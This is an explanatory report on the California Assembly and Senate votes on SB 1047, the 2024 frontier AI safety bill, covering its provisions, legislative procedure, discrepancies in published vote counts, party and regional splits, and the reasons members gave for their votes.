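# The final California Assembly and Senate votes on SB 1047, August 2024

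## What the bill required and how a California bill passes in the last week of a session

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and guard against those risks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and the Senate first passed it in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

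On the evening of the Assembly vote in late August, Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that the argument over the bill had become national, with prominent figures criticising and praising it.

### What developers would have had to do

The Assembly amended the bill on 22 August, and neither chamber changed the text after that. The enrolled bill (the final text that both chambers passed, prepared for delivery to the governor) therefore has the wording members voted on (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

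Most of the duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the start of training. A model was also covered if a company made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Developers estimated these costs themselves, and their estimates had to be reasonable.

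From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds each year by regulation. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. However low the agency set the computing thresholds, the bill would therefore not have covered a start-up that spent $20 million training a model from scratch.

The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. Read literally, it counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly every cheap modification a hobbyist might make. It is hard to tell whether the drafters intended this.

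The danger that developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which meant any of the following, if a covered model or derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or for which it gave precise instructions;
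- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The last item is open-ended, and a court would have had to decide what it covered. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have put its developer in breach. It also excluded harm from a larger piece of software that included the model, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

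Before training began, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, which mattered to companies that publish their models openly. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, what protections it would apply and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and the state Attorney General could ask for the full one.

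Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary language of negligence law, and the bill gave courts factors to weigh in applying it, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

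From 1 January 2026, the bill required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report to the Attorney General any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters). Companies that rent out very large computing clusters also had duties, mainly to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

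The bill gave the Attorney General the power to enforce it by suing. The main civil penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction.

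The bill barred developers from stopping employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even to models that the rest of the bill did not cover. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

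The bill would have set up two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor and four by the legislature's leadership, would have approved the regulations. A 14-member consortium would have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and others. The CalCompute section would have taken effect only if a later state budget paid for it.

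### What the August amendments removed

Several members who spoke on the floor compared this text with an earlier, tougher one. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August subject to amendments, which appeared in print on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had asked for changes, and Crouse (2024) named it in the headline *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The largest deletion was the Frontier Model Division, which would have been a new state office. In June the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had planned to let that office update the definition of a covered model, but the final text gave this task to the existing Government Operations Agency. Legislators also removed the threat of perjury charges from the compliance statements,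 softened the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care", and confined the main penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. They added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning at the same time. Developers lost ground on audits, which the June committee had wanted to begin in 2028 and the final text had begin in 2026.

### From third reading to concurrence

Both chambers must pass a bill in identical words before it can go to the governor. Each chamber gives the bill three readings. The state constitution, as quoted by the news site California Globe, requires these to fall on three separate days unless two thirds of the chamber's members vote to waive this. At third reading, members debate the bill on the floor and vote on passage. SB 1047 reached third reading in the Assembly twice. Members amended it on 22 August and voted on passage six days later,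 according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

A senator has no seat in the Assembly, so an Assembly member, called the floor manager, has to present a senator's bill there. For SB 1047 this was Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura. Likewise, a senator presents an Assembly member's bill in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA AB1008* gives the voting history of a privacy bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and its title for the Senate roll call ends "By Umberg", after the senator who presented the bill there.

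Article IV, section 8 of the state constitution, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, bars a chamber from passing a bill unless its final form has been in print and on the internet for at least 72 hours. The rule comes from a 2016 ballot measure. The League of Women Voters of California's voter guide *Proposition 54* (2016) describes the practice it targeted, "gut and amend", in which legislators replaced every word of a bill at the last minute, sometimes with text on a different subject. The rule can be waived only in a state of emergency, if the governor requests it in writing and two thirds of the chamber's members agree.

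The 72-hour wait after SB 1047's last amendment had ended by 25 August, so the Assembly was free to vote on the 28th. The last day for passing bills was 31 August, so any new version had to be online by midnight on the 28th, and both chambers would then have had to pass it in the closing moments of the session. By the time the Assembly voted, members could in practice only pass or reject the existing text.

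The legislature's joint rules also set 23 August as the last day for floor amendments, but this deadline was much easier to waive. According to Plural Policy, a site that tracks state legislation, the Assembly voted 63 to 0 on 27 August to suspend the deadline for another bill, amended that bill the same day and passed it on the 31st. The Senate agreed to the changes a few hours later.

An ordinary bill needs the votes of a majority of each house's full membership, by a roll call entered in the house's journal, its official record. The *Constitution of the State of California* (California State Assembly, 2017) gives the Assembly 80 members and the Senate 40, so a bill needs 41 ayes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, however many members are present. A vote of 40 to 0 in the Assembly fails. Not voting therefore has the same effect on whether a bill passes as voting no, although it isn't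 counted as a no.

The California State Assembly's *HR 1*, the chamber's standing rules from the 2019–20 session, sets the quorum at 41 members, which is also the number of ayes a bill needs. On the morning of the SB 1047 vote, the presiding officer, Jim Wood, told members at 10:25 that a session due to start at 10:00 could not begin its business until they arrived, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024).

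The vote count can change after the presiding officer announces it. The rules let a member add a missing vote or change one, as long as the outcome stays the same, so a total in that evening's news can differ from the one in the journal.

Because the Assembly had amended SB 1047, the bill then had to go back to the Senate for concurrence, a vote on whether to accept the amendments. Concurrence takes the same majority, 21 ayes. If the Senate had refused, the two chambers would have had to negotiate a common text in a conference committee, with two days of the session left and the 72-hour rule still in force.

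The California State Senate's printed agenda, the *Senate Daily File* (2024), lists concurrence votes under "Unfinished Business", ahead of third reading. These votes can be very quick. In one transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*, the bill's author asked for an aye vote, nobody else spoke, and the secretary called the roll and then called the absent members again before the presiding officer announced a vote of 37 to 0.

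The Assembly's rules can impose a wait before a concurrence vote, though the chamber can lift it. According to Plural Policy, one privacy bill that came back from the Senate on 28 August was not due for a vote until the 30th under Assembly Rule 77, but members suspended the rule and voted on the 29th. The Senate took up SB 1047 the day after it arrived from the Assembly.

Both the constitution and the joint rules set the 31 August deadline for passing bills, according to the calendar in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily File* (2024). California's legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill that stalls in the first year can come back the following January, when a separate set of deadlines applies. Because 2024 was the second year, any bill without a final vote by the end of August failed, and its author would have had to reintroduce it and start again from the first committee.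 The session formally ended on 30 November, and a new legislature met on 2 December. The governor had until 30 September to sign or veto bills that passed in the last days.

### Party strength and the bill's earlier votes

Assembly Democrats could have passed SB 1047 without Republican votes. The Assembly's list of members for 29 August has 62 Democrats and 17 Republicans, with the 32nd district seat vacant. Twenty-one Democrats could have withheld their votes and the bill would still have reached the 41 it needed.

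The Senate's list for the same day has 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans. One of the nine, Marie Alvarado-Gil, had left the Democrats earlier that month, so the balance was 32 to 8 when the Senate first voted on the bill in May. In August, the bill could pass without any Republican votes even if ten Democrats didn't vote for it.

The bill had won every vote up to that point, as the action history on FastDemocracy records:

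| Date (2024) | Body | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |

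The zero counts of no votes make the bill look less contested than it was. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists three Republicans, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, as not voting on SB 1047 in June, though all three voted aye on two other bills that day. In August, the committee vote that sent the bill to the floor with softening amendments had three noes, the most the bill had drawn at any stage.

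## The Assembly floor vote of 28 August

### The week before the vote

The Assembly first planned to vote on SB 1047 on 20 August, as Waters (2024) reported the day before in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*. It did not vote that day, and the bill was amended on the 22nd. The Assembly sat again on Tuesday the 27th without voting on the bill, which left four days of the session.

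On Wednesday 28 August, SB 1047 was item 126 on the Assembly's daily file, among the Senate bills awaiting third reading. The presiding officer can take items out of order, and that afternoon he went from item 123 back to item 69, then forward to 126, according to the CalMatters transcript.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which gives clock times for much of the day, records that 77 members answered the morning roll call. The other two sitting members, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were on leave because of illness, so no bill could get more than 77 votes. Jim Wood, the Speaker pro Tempore (the member who usually presides over floor sessions), told members that about a hundred bills had come back from the Senate and to be ready to present their own for concurrence. The Assembly therefore switched between voting on Senate bills at third reading and on Assembly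 bills the Senate had amended.

Democrats left the floor for a private caucus meeting from 11:04 a.m. to 12:08 p.m. The Journal records the meeting's times but not its subject, so SB 1047 may or may not have come up. After lunch the chamber paused for two ceremonies, one for a retiring staff member and one for departing legislators, and came back at 3 p.m.

Members then passed nine Senate bills in about half an hour. Two were also Wiener's. SB 957 dealt with collecting health data about sexual orientation and gender identity, and SB 966 would have licensed the companies that manage prescription drug benefits for health insurers. No member voted against either bill. SB 1047 came up next, as Wiener's third bill of the afternoon.

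### Who spoke, and for how long

Wiener had come over from the Senate and was on the Assembly floor when Steve Bennett presented the bill. Four other members then spoke, all in favour, and Bennett closed. The transcript has no timestamps, so the times below are estimates based on the length of each speech, assuming about 150 words a minute.

| Order | Speaker | Main point | Words (approx.) | Time (approx.) |
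|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steve Bennett, opening | The bill asks companies only to do their own checks | 350 | 2½ minutes |
| 2 | Devon Mathis | Big technology companies need some rule | 250 | 1½ minutes |
| 3 | Jim Wood | California should not wait for Congress | 410 | 2½ minutes |
| 4 | Rick Chavez Zbur | The harms the bill covers are extreme | 190 | 1½ minutes |
| 5 | Al Muratsuchi | The state needs guardrails despite the risk of developers leaving | 220 | 1½ minutes |
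| 6 | Steve Bennett, closing | Answers to opponents' objections | 440 | 3 minutes |

Mathis was the only Republican to speak. All five speakers voted aye.

Sixteen members voted no, and none of them spoke. Bennett gave the longest speech of the debate, in which he listed objections that nobody had raised on the floor that afternoon and answered each in a sentence or two. They ranged from the effect on start-ups to whether the federal government should act instead. He said he did this because "I believe it is a close bill".

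The Journal places SB 1047 between two changes of presiding officer. Stephanie Nguyen, the Assistant Speaker pro Tempore, took the chair at 3:33 p.m., and Wood took it back at 3:48. The debate lasted about fifteen minutes, but the transcript shows that both changes happened partway through it. Wood was presiding when Bennett began, and Nguyen had replaced him by the time Bennett finished. This let Wood speak for the bill from the floor. He was back in the chair before Muratsuchi spoke, as Muratsuchi confirmed by addressing the chair as "Speaker Pro Tem" and saying that he, like Wood, did not fully understand AI.

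The Journal's times for changes of chair are probably not exact, so they don't establish that Muratsuchi's speech, Bennett's close and the vote all came after 3:48. The Journal puts the two changes fifteen minutes apart, but the three speeches that Nguyen presided over run to about 850 words, or roughly six minutes. Adding all of Bennett's opening would bring that to only eight or nine minutes. The clerks probably enter a change of chair at the nearest break between bills. They seem to have done so a few minutes earlier on SB 984, a bill about construction contracts. Wood returns to the chair before the vote on that bill in the transcript, but after it in the Journal.

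On that reading, the debate and vote took place between 3:33 and 3:48, with about twelve and a half minutes of speeches and the rest for the roll call. The debate was long for that afternoon, when most bills passed after one short speech. SB 966 had taken longer, with five members speaking in support besides its floor manager.

### The roll call

After Bennett's closing remarks, Wood had the clerk open the roll. According to the transcript, he repeated the chair's usual formula, "All those vote who desire to vote", eight times before telling the clerk to close the roll. On most bills that day, the presiding officer used it three times. Wood announced 41 ayes and 9 noes and declared the bill passed.

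The bill received 41 ayes, exactly the number it needed in the Assembly. With one fewer, it would have failed on that roll call unless Bennett had asked to place it on call, which suspends a vote before the chair announces a result so that supporters can look for more votes. The transcript contains no such request. Wood kept the roll open until the bill had enough votes, then moved straight to the next item.

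Taken alone, the figure of 41 is weaker evidence of a narrow escape than it looks. The chair can close the roll once a bill has enough ayes, even if many members have yet to vote. Earlier the same day Wood announced 41 to 0 on SB 1150, which corrected an outdated heading in the state's divorce law. Nobody opposed it, and the Journal has it passing by 77 to 0. The announced figures for other bills that day were also far below the final ones:

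| Bill | Subject | Announced | Journal | Ayes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1150 | Surnames after divorce | 41–0 | 77–0 | 36 |
| AB 310 | State hospitals | 42–0 | 74–2 | 32 |
| AB 2146 | Product safety | 50–0 | 77–0 | 27 |
| SB 942 | Labelling AI-generated content | 48–0 | 73–0 | 25 |
| SB 1187 | Tribal housing | 55–0 | 77–0 | 22 |
| SB 957 | Health data collection | 46–0 | 66–0 | 20 |
| SB 966 | Pharmacy benefit managers | 58–0 | 70–0 | 12 |
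| SB 984 | Construction contracts | 53–3 | 65–3 | 12 |
| SB 1047 | AI safety | 41–9 | 48–16 | 7 |

SB 1047 gained the fewest ayes after the announcement, and it gained just as many noes, so there were not many supporters who had merely been slow to vote. This, the eight calls for votes and Bennett's own remark make it fairly clear that the bill had trouble reaching 41 votes during the roll call. It is harder to say how much trouble, because the record doesn't show how the tally changed while the roll was open. The bill finished seven votes above the minimum.

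### Why the published counts differ

News outlets and Wiener's office published several different results, mostly because they took their counts at different times. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* gives the same 41 to 9 count as the transcript and places the vote "late Wednesday afternoon". Bloomberg also reported 41 to 9. The version of Ghaffary's Bloomberg story that Fortune carried is timed at 8:19 p.m. Eastern (5:19 p.m. in Sacramento), about an hour and a half after the vote. Reporters who used the announced count were correct at the time. The Assembly still had an evening of business ahead, and Wood had told members that morning to expect dinner in the building.

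Other counts were higher. The trade publication Campus Technology reported 45 to 15, and Wiener's office reported 49 to 15. The office's press release quotes Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill, commenting on the floor vote. The office therefore probably finished the release some time after the announcement, when members had had time to add votes.

Put in order, these counts look like successive readings of the same roll call as members added their votes:

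| Count | Source | Votes recorded | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41–9 | Wood's announcement, LAist, Bloomberg | 50 | – |
| 45–15 | Campus Technology | 60 | 4 more ayes, 6 more noes |
| 49–15 | Wiener's office | 64 | 4 more ayes |
| 48–16 | Journal | 64 | 1 fewer aye, 1 more no |

This order is a reconstruction. The Journal prints only the final list and does not time the added votes, so it doesn't show whether the tally ever stood at 45 to 15 or 49 to 15. Either figure could be a mistake that happens to fit this order.

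KQED, the public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported 41 to 16, which does not fit the sequence. All seven extra noes would have had to come in before any extra ayes, and the no count would then have had to fall by one before the counts of 45 to 15 and 49 to 15. A much simpler explanation is that someone combined the ayes from the announcement with the noes from the final record.

The last change in the tally, from 49–15 to 48–16, kept the total at 64. One member could have switched from aye to no, or one could have withdrawn an aye while another added a no. The rules would have allowed a switch because the bill had eight more ayes than the 41 it needed. With only 41 ayes, a switch would have been out of order because it would have left the bill one vote short.

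The Journal normally names members who add or change votes. When a member adds a vote, the name appears in the final list, as must have happened with the 36 ayes that SB 1150 gained. When a member changes a vote, the clerks usually print a note headed "Vote Changes" under the roll call. These notes show that Assembly Member Lowenthal changed from aye to not voting on SB 1371, a bill about checking the ages of people buying alcohol, and that Rodriguez and Valencia did the same on AB 2801, a bill about tenancies. SB 895, an education bill, has a change from aye to no, and a change of that kind would explain the last step on SB 1047.

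The versions of the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) corrected on 19 September and 18 December 2024 list the same names and totals for SB 1047, and neither has a note of a vote change. No official record names a member who switched sides. Either a member switched and the clerks left out the note, or nobody switched and the figure from Wiener's office was off by one on each side. The second seems a little more likely because the clerks routinely recorded changes on other bills that day, but the evidence is thin either way.

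Neither Wood's announcement nor the Journal shows which members cast the 41 votes that passed the bill and which added theirs once it had enough to pass. Wood read out totals, and the Journal lists all 48 ayes in alphabetical order.

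## How Assembly votes divided by party and region

### Votes by party

The California State Assembly's Journal lists the ayes and noes on SB 1047 by surname, with no party beside them. Matching the names to the Assembly's list of members for the following day gives this division:

| Party | Members | Aye | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62 | 46 (74%) | 7 (11%) | 9 (15%) |
| Republicans | 17 | 2 (12%) | 9 (53%) | 6 (35%) |
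| All | 79 | 48 (61%) | 16 (20%) | 15 (19%) |

The Journal does not list the members who did not vote. Removing the 64 members with recorded votes from the 79 sitting members leaves 15, which matches FastDemocracy's total. Some members share surnames. Robert Rivas, the Speaker, is listed as "Mr. Speaker" among the ayes, while Luz Rivas, also a Democrat, is among the noes. Juan Carrillo voted aye, and Wendy Carrillo did not vote.

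The vote mostly followed party lines. Among members who voted, 87 percent of Democrats said aye and 82 percent of Republicans said no. Guessing aye for every Democrat and no for every Republican would have predicted 55 of the 64 votes correctly, compared with 48 for guessing aye for everyone.

Party predicts the Assembly vote on SB 1047 better than anything else on the record, but it was not a strict party-line vote. Seven of the bill's 16 opponents were Democrats, and only nine of the 17 Republicans present that day voted against it. Earlier the same afternoon, the Assembly had divided strictly by party on SB 1337, an elections bill, with 55 Democrats voting for it and all 17 Republicans voting against it.

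The bill did not need Republican votes, since the final count included 46 Democratic ayes, five more than the required 41. The record does not show whether any Republicans were among the 41 ayes first announced on the floor.

Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron were the only two Republicans who voted aye. Waldron often voted with Democrats. On at least five other bills that day, on subjects as different as state highways and workers' compensation, she was the only Republican to vote aye, while the other 16 voted no. Her vote on SB 1047 is therefore probably weak evidence of her views on AI.

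Mathis voted with Democrats less often. He opposed the elections bill and a bill on election deepfakes that every Democrat who voted supported, but he voted aye on AB 3048, a privacy bill that 12 Republicans opposed. He was also the only Republican who spoke on SB 1047, so his aye looks more like a decision about that bill.

### Votes by region

Assembly districts often cross county lines, so a regional table needs a rule for placing them. The table below puts each member in the county of his or her home town and then groups the counties:

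- the Bay Area is Marin, Solano, Contra Costa, Alameda, San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara;
- the Inland Empire is Riverside and San Bernardino;
- the Sacramento area is Sacramento, Placer and Yolo;
- the Central Valley runs from San Joaquin County south to Kern;
- "coast and north" takes in the coast from Ventura to Santa Cruz, and everything from Sonoma County to the Oregon border.

Sonoma County usually counts as part of the Bay Area, but this section groups it with the north because the only Assembly member living there, Jim Wood of Healdsburg, represented a district that extended to the Oregon border. This grouping is unofficial, and the roll call doesn't list where members live.

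| Region | Members | Aye | No | Not voting | Democrats voting aye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 14 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 of 14 |
| San Diego County | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Los Angeles County | 22 | 18 | 1 | 3 | 18 of 21 |
| Coast and north | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 7 |
| Inland Empire | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Central Valley | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Sacramento area | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
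| Orange County | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 79 | 48 | 16 | 15 | 46 of 62 |

Members from the top four regions voted 41 to 3 for the bill, with seven not voting. Members from the bottom four voted 13 to 7 against it, with eight not voting. No member from Orange County voted for the bill.

Party explains some of the regional gap, because 13 of the 17 Republicans came from the bottom four regions. But among Democrats alone, 40 of 47 (85 percent) voted aye in the top four regions, compared with 6 of 15 (40 percent) in the bottom four. The bottom-four group is small, and one of its members, Sabrina Cervantes, was away ill. Three more ayes would have raised its share to 60 percent. Democratic support does seem to have differed by region, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

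Several members could reasonably count toward a different region. Gail Pellerin of Santa Cruz also represented part of Santa Clara County, and Jacqui Irwin of Thousand Oaks, in Ventura County, also represented part of Los Angeles County. Laurie Davies and Kate Sanchez lived in Orange County, but Davies's district extended into San Diego County and Sanchez's into Riverside County. Tom Lackey and Juan Carrillo, both of Palmdale, and Freddie Rodriguez of Pomona had districts that crossed from Los Angeles County into San Bernardino County. Counting Davies in San Diego County would give that county its first no vote, and counting Irwin in Los Angeles County would give that county its second. In every case, Orange County still has no aye votes and the Bay Area still has one no vote.

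### The seven Democrats who voted no

The seven came from six of the eight regions:

| Member | District | Main places | Democrats from nearby districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmeet Bains | 35 | Bakersfield area, Delano | Arambula and Soria aye |
| Jacqui Irwin | 42 | Thousand Oaks | Bennett aye |
| Evan Low | 26 | Cupertino, Sunnyvale, Santa Clara | Berman, Kalra and Lee aye |
| Kevin McCarty | 6 | Sacramento | Aguiar-Curry aye, Nguyen not voting |
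| Cottie Petrie-Norris | 73 | Irvine, Costa Mesa | Quirk-Silva not voting |
| Luz Rivas | 43 | North-east San Fernando Valley | Friedman, Gabriel and Schiavo aye |
| Avelino Valencia | 68 | Anaheim, Santa Ana | Quirk-Silva not voting |

The seven do not look like a regional bloc. Only Petrie-Norris and Valencia came from the same region, and five had at least one Democrat nearby who voted for the bill.

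Wanting to look friendly to business in a marginal seat could explain the votes of Bains or Petrie-Norris, but it fits badly for Low, McCarty and Luz Rivas, whose districts are safely Democratic. Pilar Schiavo of the Santa Clarita area and Esmeralda Soria of Fresno both voted aye, even though they had won close races in 2022.

Seven Democrats voted against SB 1047, an unusually high number for that day. The California State Assembly voted on more than a hundred measures between the first bill of the morning and SB 1375, a workforce bill taken up that evening. No other measure in that period drew more than three Democratic noes, and only SB 1418, a land-use bill, drew three. SB 1047 also received the fewest ayes. The next lowest total was 49, for SB 1280, a waste management bill.

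Democrats could withhold support more quietly by not voting. The Journal's notes of vote changes over the same period show Democrats changing an aye vote 21 times, 19 times to not voting and twice to no. Some of these changes may correct a mistaken vote. Not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no, so the seven Democrats who voted no went further than they needed to if they only wanted to withhold support.

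### Did Silicon Valley's members oppose the bill?

Most of Silicon Valley's representatives voted for the bill, but Low, whose district included Apple's home city of Cupertino, voted no.

Silicon Valley has no official boundary. A generous version takes in the six members whose districts cover most of San Mateo and Santa Clara counties:

- Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters: aye;
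- Ash Kalra of San Jose: aye;
- Alex Lee, whose district included Milpitas and part of San Jose: aye;
- Diane Papan of San Mateo: aye;
- Gail Pellerin, whose district joined Santa Cruz to southern Santa Clara County: aye;
- Evan Low: no.

These members voted five to one in favour, or three to one without Papan and Pellerin, who lived outside Santa Clara County. Low cast the only no vote in the whole Bay Area group. Matt Haney and Phil Ting, the two members from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, both voted aye.

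The claim may come from confusing Assembly members with politicians who had no vote in the Assembly. KQED reported that several Democrats in California's congressional delegation had called for a veto, and that Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, also opposed the bill. Josh Becker of Menlo Park voted no in the state Senate the next day.

It may also come from confusing the technology industry with the people who live near it. KQED reported that Google and Meta argued the bill's testing requirements and enforcement would hold back fast-moving companies and discourage the sharing of code. Berman, whose district includes Google's headquarters, voted for the bill. The roll call doesn't show whether his constituents agreed with him.

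### Other AI bills on the same day

The Assembly passed at least five other AI bills on 28 August, which suggests that Democrats were not simply divided about regulating AI. The descriptions below draw on KQED's round-up of the session, and the party counts come from matching names in the Journal.

| Bill | Subject | Total | Democrats (aye–no) | Republicans (aye–no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Standards for state contracts for AI services | 75–0 | 59–0 | 16–0 |
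| AB 2355 | Disclosing AI in political advertising | 75–0 | 59–0 | 16–0 |
| SB 942 | Labelling and detecting AI-generated content | 73–0 | 58–0 | 15–0 |
| AB 2602 | Limits on digital replicas of people | 73–0 | 59–0 | 14–0 |
| AB 2655 | Removing or labelling election deepfakes | 59–8 | 59–0 | 0–8 |
| SB 1047 | Safety duties for the largest models | 48–16 | 46–7 | 2–9 |

Of the 60 Democrats present that day, 58 or 59 voted aye on each of the other five bills, and none voted no. SB 1047 received at least a dozen fewer Democratic ayes than any of those bills.

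AB 2655 was also contested. It would have made large online platforms remove or label deceptive election content within 72 hours of a user's report. Every Democrat who voted supported it, eight Republicans voted against it, and the other nine Republicans did not vote. SB 1047 is the only one of the six bills on which Democrats voted both for and against.

The seven Democrats who opposed SB 1047 supported other AI legislation. Six voted aye on all five of the other bills. Bains voted aye on three and has no recorded vote on SB 892 or SB 942. Irwin was the floor manager for SB 892 and presented it earlier the same afternoon. Most of the nine Republicans who voted no on SB 1047 also supported the other bills. Eight of them voted for SB 942, and Jim Patterson did not vote on it.

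One problem with the comparison is that the three Assembly bills were back for concurrence, which is usually an easier vote because the chamber has already passed an earlier version. SB 892 and SB 942, which passed without a no vote, are the fairer comparison because they were at third reading, like SB 1047.

The more serious problem is that these bills all reached a final floor vote, and AI bills that ran into heavy opposition often did not. According to KQED, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew AB 2930, her bill on AI discrimination, after the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment. Nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including some well outside the technology industry. Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content, failed because the Senate never took it up, even though Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it.

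Democrats might well have split on AB 2930 too if it had come to a final vote in its original form. SB 1047 was therefore unusual partly because it reached the floor while people were still fighting over it. Other AI bills may have divided Democrats that year without producing a split vote on the record.

### What one roll call cannot prove

Assembly Democrats cast 46 ayes and seven noes. With so few noes, almost any trait used to explain the split will produce a pattern.

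Three of the seven Democrats who voted no (43 percent) were on the November 2024 ballot for another office: Low and Luz Rivas for Congress, and McCarty for mayor of Sacramento. At least five of the Democrats who voted aye (about 11 percent) were also running for another office: Laura Friedman for Congress; Tim Grayson, Eloise Gómez Reyes and Akilah Weber for the state Senate; and Brian Maienschein for San Diego city attorney.

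Seven Democrats picked at random from these 53 would include three or more candidates about one time in sixteen. A pattern that common by chance would be weak evidence that candidacy affected the vote, even if candidacy were the only trait checked. Committee seats, donors, professional background and marginal districts are just as easy to check, and one of them was likely to line up with the no votes by chance. It is also unclear how candidacy would have affected votes, since Friedman and Low were both running for Congress and voted on opposite sides.

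District interests are similarly hard to use as an explanation. Low and Berman represented neighbouring districts with many technology workers and large technology companies, but they voted differently, so representing Silicon Valley cannot by itself explain Low's vote. Local pressure may still have influenced either of them, since their districts were not identical. A regional explanation is harder to dismiss in Orange County, where none of the three Democrats voted aye, but three people are too few to tell whether the cause was the county, their own views or their conversations with one another.

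The Journal also does not record donations. Testing whether donations changed votes would require data on contributions to all 53 Democrats who voted, not just the seven who voted no. Even then, donations could match votes without having changed them, because companies often give to legislators who already agree with them. Technology companies did lobby on that year's AI bills, and KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring. This is evidence that the companies cared about the outcome, but it does not show which members they persuaded, if any.

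## The reasons members gave for voting yes or no

Most members never explained their votes on SB 1047. Of the 48 who voted aye, 43 said nothing in the floor debate, and none of the 16 who voted no spoke, so evidence of their reasons has to come from what they said elsewhere. There is a fair amount for the yes side. For the no side, it is mostly questions and remarks from committee hearings in June and July, when members were considering an earlier, stricter version of the bill.

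### Reasons for voting yes

Steve Bennett, the floor manager, told the Assembly that the bill required companies only to do their own checks. Wiener had been making a fuller version of this argument for months. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he told members on 18 June that the large AI laboratories all said they were testing their models for catastrophic risks or intended to. A few weeks earlier in Seoul, some had signed a public pledge to do so. He said the bill would make them keep their word.

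Wiener argued that a law was needed even though the companies were already testing, because nobody knew who would be running them in a year or in five years, or what pressure for profit they would be under by then. Ari Kagan, an AI start-up founder who testified for one of the bill's co-sponsors, said that developers who keep voluntary promises fall behind careless ones. Kagan's argument seems stronger, since it holds even if every executive is sincere.

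After the Senate vote, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure". That was generous, since the final text required audits and incident reports as well as testing, and violations could lead to lawsuits. The companies' voluntary pledges had no such penalties.

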